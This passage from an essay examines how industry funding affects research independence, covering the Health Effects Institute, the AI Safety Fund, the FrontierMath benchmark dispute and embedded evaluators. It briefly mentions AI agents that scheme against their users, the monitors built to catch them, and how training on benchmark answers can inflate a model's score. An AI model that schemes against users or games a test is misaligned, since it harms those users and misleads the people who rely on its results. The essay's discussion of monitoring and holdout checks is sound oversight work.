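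The institute's newer work on oil and gas is a closer test of its independence from industrial sponsors. ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and the oilfield services company Halliburton help to fund it, alongside the EPA and a foundation, according to HEI Energy's *Sponsors*. In December 2025 the institute published a study by Meredith Franklin of the University of Toronto, who found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around her study sites. Another study that month was more favourable to the companies, suggesting that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps to limit harmful exposure. Publishing both kinds of result is consistent with the programme's rules, although these studies measured pollution and noise, not deaths.

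### What the institute's independence costs, and who pays for it now

Independent selection and review take money that could have gone to research. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows $4.8 million spent on research studies in the main programme in the year to June 2025. Planning, selecting and managing studies and reviewing their results cost another $1.5 million, or about 32 cents for every dollar of research. Any competent funder would have some of these costs, so only part of the $1.5 million was spent on independence.

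The EPA's grants for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, while industry contributions stayed close to $5.3 million. If all the industry money went to that programme, the EPA's share of their combined funding for it fell from 45 to 30 per cent. Over the same period, the EPA's contracts for energy research rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million. The EPA therefore still provided over half of the institute's total income, but most of its money was for energy research.

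The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received that year, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million. But the entire fall came from money donors had set aside for particular purposes, and the institute's unrestricted reserves rose slightly.

The EPA has since promised a new grant of $15 million from September 2025 to August 2030, an average of $3 million a year. That is more than it gave the main programme in the latest accounts but less than it gave the year before. If industry contributions stay level, the EPA will provide a little over a third of the two sponsors' money for the programme. In September 2025, the EPA also started to break up its Office of Research and Development, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development*. That office was one of the institute's listed sponsors, but the new grant came through the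 Office of Air and Radiation.

A government sponsor also has aims of its own. The goals attached to the award include clean air, but also restoring American "energy dominance" and bringing back car industry jobs. These are general goals of the agency, and there is no sign that they have affected any study. But the institute depends on both sponsors renewing its funding every five years. If the EPA left in 2030, the committees could go on working as before, but the institute would have lost the sponsor that made industry's money easier to trust.

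### The AI Safety Fund and its change of administrator

Developers have also paid jointly for safety research. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Some of the money came from philanthropists: the investor Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two foundations.

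At first a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund rather than the companies themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described Meridian as the fund's independent administrator. But the separation was never complete, since Meridian's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) said the institute would draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies.

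In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. Applications for the second round of grants had closed in January, while Meridian was still in charge. In December the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million. They were selected from over 100 proposals after what the Forum called a rigorous review, but the Forum did not name the reviewers or say whether Meridian had chosen the recipients before closing.

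Several of the 11 projects could embarrass the donors. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the nonprofit SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. None of the project titles concerns how AI companies are governed or whether they should slow down. The calls for proposals, which covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content, went out months before the Forum's takeover, so the takeover cannot explain that gap.

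The takeover may matter more for the money that remains. The Forum, an industry body, plans to spend it on "narrowly-scoped" projects aimed at urgent obstacles to safety, and will now decide which obstacles are urgent. According to a copy of the transition notice on another website, the AI Safety Fund said the Forum's closeness to developers would help it match grants to emerging priorities. That may be true, since a group in daily contact with developers could spot a new problem sooner than a general-purpose administrator. But that closeness also means the fund no longer meets the usual definition of arm's-length funding.

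The Health Effects Institute would survive the loss of any one committee member or manager, because its rules do not depend on a particular contractor. But the AI Safety Fund's separation from its donors depended on its outside administrator, Meridian, staying in business. The donors could have replaced Meridian with another outside administrator, or appointed a selection committee that the Forum could not dismiss.

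### Developers' money in public and charitable bodies

Developers contribute to the Alignment Project, but a public body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs the competition. If OpenAI withdrew its contribution, which equals about a fifth of the first round, most of the projects could continue, whereas a fellowship that a company runs alone would end if that company withdrew.

AISI's control over selection is a real protection, since a developer that disliked a proposal would have to persuade officials to reject it. But officials have their own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. AISI needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, and the British government wants AI companies to invest in the country. A civil servant choosing between two equally good proposals might prefer the one less likely to annoy a donor, and nobody outside would know. AISI publishes the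 list of winners, so outsiders can look for a pattern, but they could check much more thoroughly if it also published summaries of the rejected proposals.

Much less is known about the Youth AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation fund it, according to PulseAugur's *AI Safety Institute Faces Conflict of Interest Concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary of a social media post. The post quoted the technology blogger John Gruber, who was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspector". His suspicion is understandable, but an industry-funded institute can still publish findings that industry dislikes, as the Health Effects Institute has done with funding from vehicle makers. To judge the youth institute fairly, one would need to know who appoints its leaders, whether it must show donors its findings before publishing them, and how long the donors have committed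 to fund it.

Having two rival companies as donors gives the institute some protection if it criticises one of them, but much less if it concludes that children should not use chatbots at all.

### FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics test shows how much access to data and contractual limits on disclosure can matter. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, published the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. It had paid mathematicians to write hundreds of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch kept nearly all of them secret, because a model trained on a problem and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to solve the problem. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent.

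On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and claimed a score of about 25 per cent on the benchmark. Around the same time Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. The public and many of the mathematicians had not known until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 a former Epoch contractor complained about this on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers.

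Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied there that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed o3's score was genuine but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

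Epoch gave a fuller account later that month, saying that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing a "holdout" set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying, who would see their work and what it was for. When Epoch released a harder set of 50 problems in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the funding from the start and held back 20 of the solutions.

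A holdout set, a group of test problems whose answers the developer has never seen, can reveal cheating even when the developer has promised not to cheat. Suppose a model can solve only 10 per cent of a test's mathematics problems, but scores 25 per cent because its developer trained it on some of the answers. On a holdout set of 50 similar problems, the model should solve about five. The chance of it solving 12 or more by luck is about three in a thousand. The check is weaker if the developer has the holdout questions, since it could hire mathematicians to solve them or train the model on similar ones.

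In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. The gap between this score and OpenAI's December result does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, had probably used more computing power, and had used a different selection of problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its verbal agreement.

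The secrecy did harm whether or not OpenAI influenced any of the problems. Readers in December could not properly judge OpenAI's score without knowing that it owned the test, and mathematicians who would not have helped a developer never had the chance to refuse. Epoch wrote a good benchmark and chose its own mathematicians, but it had agreed to give up control of the data and of what it could tell people about them.

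### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer can see far more than any benchmark measures. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it whether or not other companies followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations are the most concrete result so far. It will be hard to tell how much freedom the evaluators have until their public reports appear. In METR's earlier work at OpenAI, the company could remove non-public information from the report, which is a reason to read the terms of an evaluation before its conclusions.

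Embedding outside evaluators gives them access to the evidence but leaves most of the other powers with the developer. OpenAI picked the four organisations and can decline to invite them back, which gives the organisations a reason to avoid offending it. Amodei and Altman could remove much of that pressure by letting an outside body appoint the evaluators for fixed terms, say three years, and limiting any veto over publication to a list of secrets agreed in advance.

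The Six Cities reanalysis also suggests a way to check the evaluators. Harvard could not publish its participants' medical details, but it could show them to a second team that it had not chosen. A developer likewise cannot publish everything about its models. If an embedded evaluator declared a model safe, a second group could examine the same records under the same duty of confidentiality and report whether it agreed.

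The table compares the arrangements by the five powers. "Unconfirmed" means that no public evidence is known.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who picks the researchers | Who controls data and access | Who decides on publication | Who can end the funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | The institute, after consulting its sponsors | Its Research Committee, with the board's approval | The researchers, with full access for the institute | The institute, which publishes all results; researchers can also publish | The EPA or the vehicle makers, each for its own share |
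| AI Safety Fund since mid-2025 | The Frontier Model Forum | The Forum; reviewers unnamed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | The donors, by not adding more |
| Alignment Project | AISI | AISI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | The government or any donor, each for its own share |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Anthropic or the OpenAI Foundation, each for its own share |
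| FrontierMath at its launch | OpenAI commissioned the problems; Epoch designed the test | Epoch | OpenAI owned the problems and had most solutions | Epoch, but its contract kept OpenAI's role secret | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | OpenAI | Public reports planned; final say unconfirmed | OpenAI, by withdrawing access |

### Disclosure

The simplest remedy is to require researchers to disclose who supports them. In 2026 a group of philosophers published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require such disclosure from authors with ties to AI companies. More than 150 people signed it within days, according to *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry.

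Knowing who funded a philosopher's argument gives a reader a reason to look for objections the philosopher left out. A reader can check the argument without knowing who paid for it, and the essay accepts that funding cannot make a sound argument unsound. But an author can still spend pages on weak objections, deal with a strong one in two sentences, or draw a bolder conclusion than the argument supports.

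The essay supports compulsory disclosure but objects to other parts of the letter. The signatories also wanted disclosures about papers already published, and they wanted authors to declare close personal relationships with company employees, a requirement the essay considers too broad. The essay also doubts that the problem is large. It argues that most philosophical work on AI is critical, that journals are more likely to accept criticism than praise, and that academics have their own grievances against a technology that students use to write essays. A few industry-funded enthusiasts, it concludes, make the literature more balanced.

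That reply is reasonable about conclusions, but a literature full of criticism can still leave important questions unstudied. The essay is more convincing when it argues that readers should also know about money from other funders, such as the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding and has favoured social justice projects since 2020. A rule that covered every outside funder would be fairer and harder to dismiss as a campaign against one industry.

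Requiring disclosure prevents almost no research, but researchers often fail to disclose industry ties when nobody checks, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in social media research. Disclosure also doesn't remove bias, as sponsored drug trials show.

The usual funding declaration also leaves out the most useful facts. In November 2024, a note that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath would have helped readers, but a note that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers would have helped them much more. Researchers could publish the sponsor's name along with the terms of their support, including whether the sponsor saw the paper in advance or could have blocked it. A contract that forbids this disclosure is a good reason to turn down the support.

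### Pooled funds and lotteries

Pooling money under public control goes further than disclosure because the sponsor no longer chooses the researchers. The Health Effects Institute has used a version of this arrangement to fund more than 390 projects, and governments used its 2000 reanalysis in major decisions on air quality. This is the best record of any arrangement considered here, although nobody can know what the same money would have produced if it had been distributed differently.

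The main drawback for AI research may be delay. Krewski's team worked from 1998 to 2000, which was acceptable for a question about decades of exposure to polluted air. An AI developer might replace the model under study several times in two years. The AI Safety Fund took about 11 months from the close of applications to the announcement of its second round, although the change of administrator may have caused part of the delay. OpenAI promised applicants for its Superalignment Fast Grants a decision in four weeks. A pooled fund could set aside some money for urgent work, decide on those proposals within a month, and review them more fully afterwards.

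Public control does not undo the effects of earlier company funding. Holman and Bruner's simulation showed that a public agency that rewards productive researchers can make those effects worse. A former fellow who used a developer's computing resources for four months may apply to the Alignment Project with two papers, while an equally able rival has none. If the reviewers reward the papers, public money will go to the researcher the developer chose earlier. AI funders could adapt the remedy that worked in the simulation by asking applicants which of their papers used a developer's support and giving those papers less weight. They could also judge the proposal before they see the applicant's record.

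A lottery removes more of the advantage held by researchers whom developers have supported. Reviewers reject the weak proposals and then draw the winners at random from the rest. Suppose 60 proposals are good enough, half of them from the supported group, and there is money for 20. If the reviewers ranked applicants by their publications, the supported group might win 16 grants. In a lottery it would win 10 on average, and usually between 6 and 14. A lottery corrects bias in choosing among applicants, but it doesn't correct bias in who was able to become an applicant. If developers had trained 45 of the 60 applicants, that group would still win about 15 of the 20 grants in a fair draw.

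A lottery makes no use of what reviewers know about the proposals in it. Suppose ten of the 60 proposals would lead to important results. Reviewers who could recognise them would fund all ten, while a lottery would fund three or four on average. If reviewers cannot tell which good proposals will succeed, a lottery does as well as they would. The loss therefore depends on how well experts can predict research, and they are probably better at spotting hopeless proposals than at ranking strong ones.

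New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award grants in one of its schemes since 2013. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants in which 63 per cent of those who replied supported the method for that scheme and 25 per cent opposed it. Only 39 per cent replied, and the survey did not measure whether the lottery led to better or more independent research. The Alignment Project would be a good place to test this, since it could choose most of the winners from its shortlist as usual and draw the last 20 by lot.

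### Refusing the money

Many institutions refuse tobacco money whatever safeguards come with it. *How research institutions are protecting themselves from the tobacco industry's fake science* (2025) reviews the public policies of 44 journals and universities. Some journals refuse industry-funded papers, while others only require disclosure. Of the 23 universities, 18 strictly prohibit tobacco funding and the rest allow exceptions for other disciplines. The review searched for institutions with relevant policies, so its figures can't be used to estimate what share of all universities refuse the money.

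Universities' refusal to take tobacco money has not ended tobacco-funded science, because companies can take their grants to universities that still accept them. But a university that refuses keeps its name out of the industry's publicity, which no rule about selection or publication can do.

A university also loses little by refusing tobacco grants if they are a tiny part of its research income, as they were at Minnesota. A scientist who wanted to study lung cancer could apply to public agencies and charities, and gained little from the tobacco companies' cooperation. Scientists whose subject interested no other funder would have lost more.

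Researchers who refused all help from AI developers would lose much more than those who refused only money, because they would also lose access. METR, for example, has relied on developers' cooperation for most of its risk assessments. Without such help, researchers could still study open models, public incidents and the effects of AI on its users, but they could not find out what happens inside the most capable closed models before release.

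An organization that refuses developers' money but accepts access to their models, as METR largely does, avoids part of that loss. Universities could also refuse developers' money for some subjects and take it for others. Research on how to limit or govern AI companies would lose little by refusing, because it needs little computing power and developers offer it little money now. Research on the inner workings of large models would lose much more, unless a public fund paid for the computing. A legislature could reduce the loss further by requiring developers to give qualified researchers access, so that those who refused a company's money would not have to depend on its goodwill.
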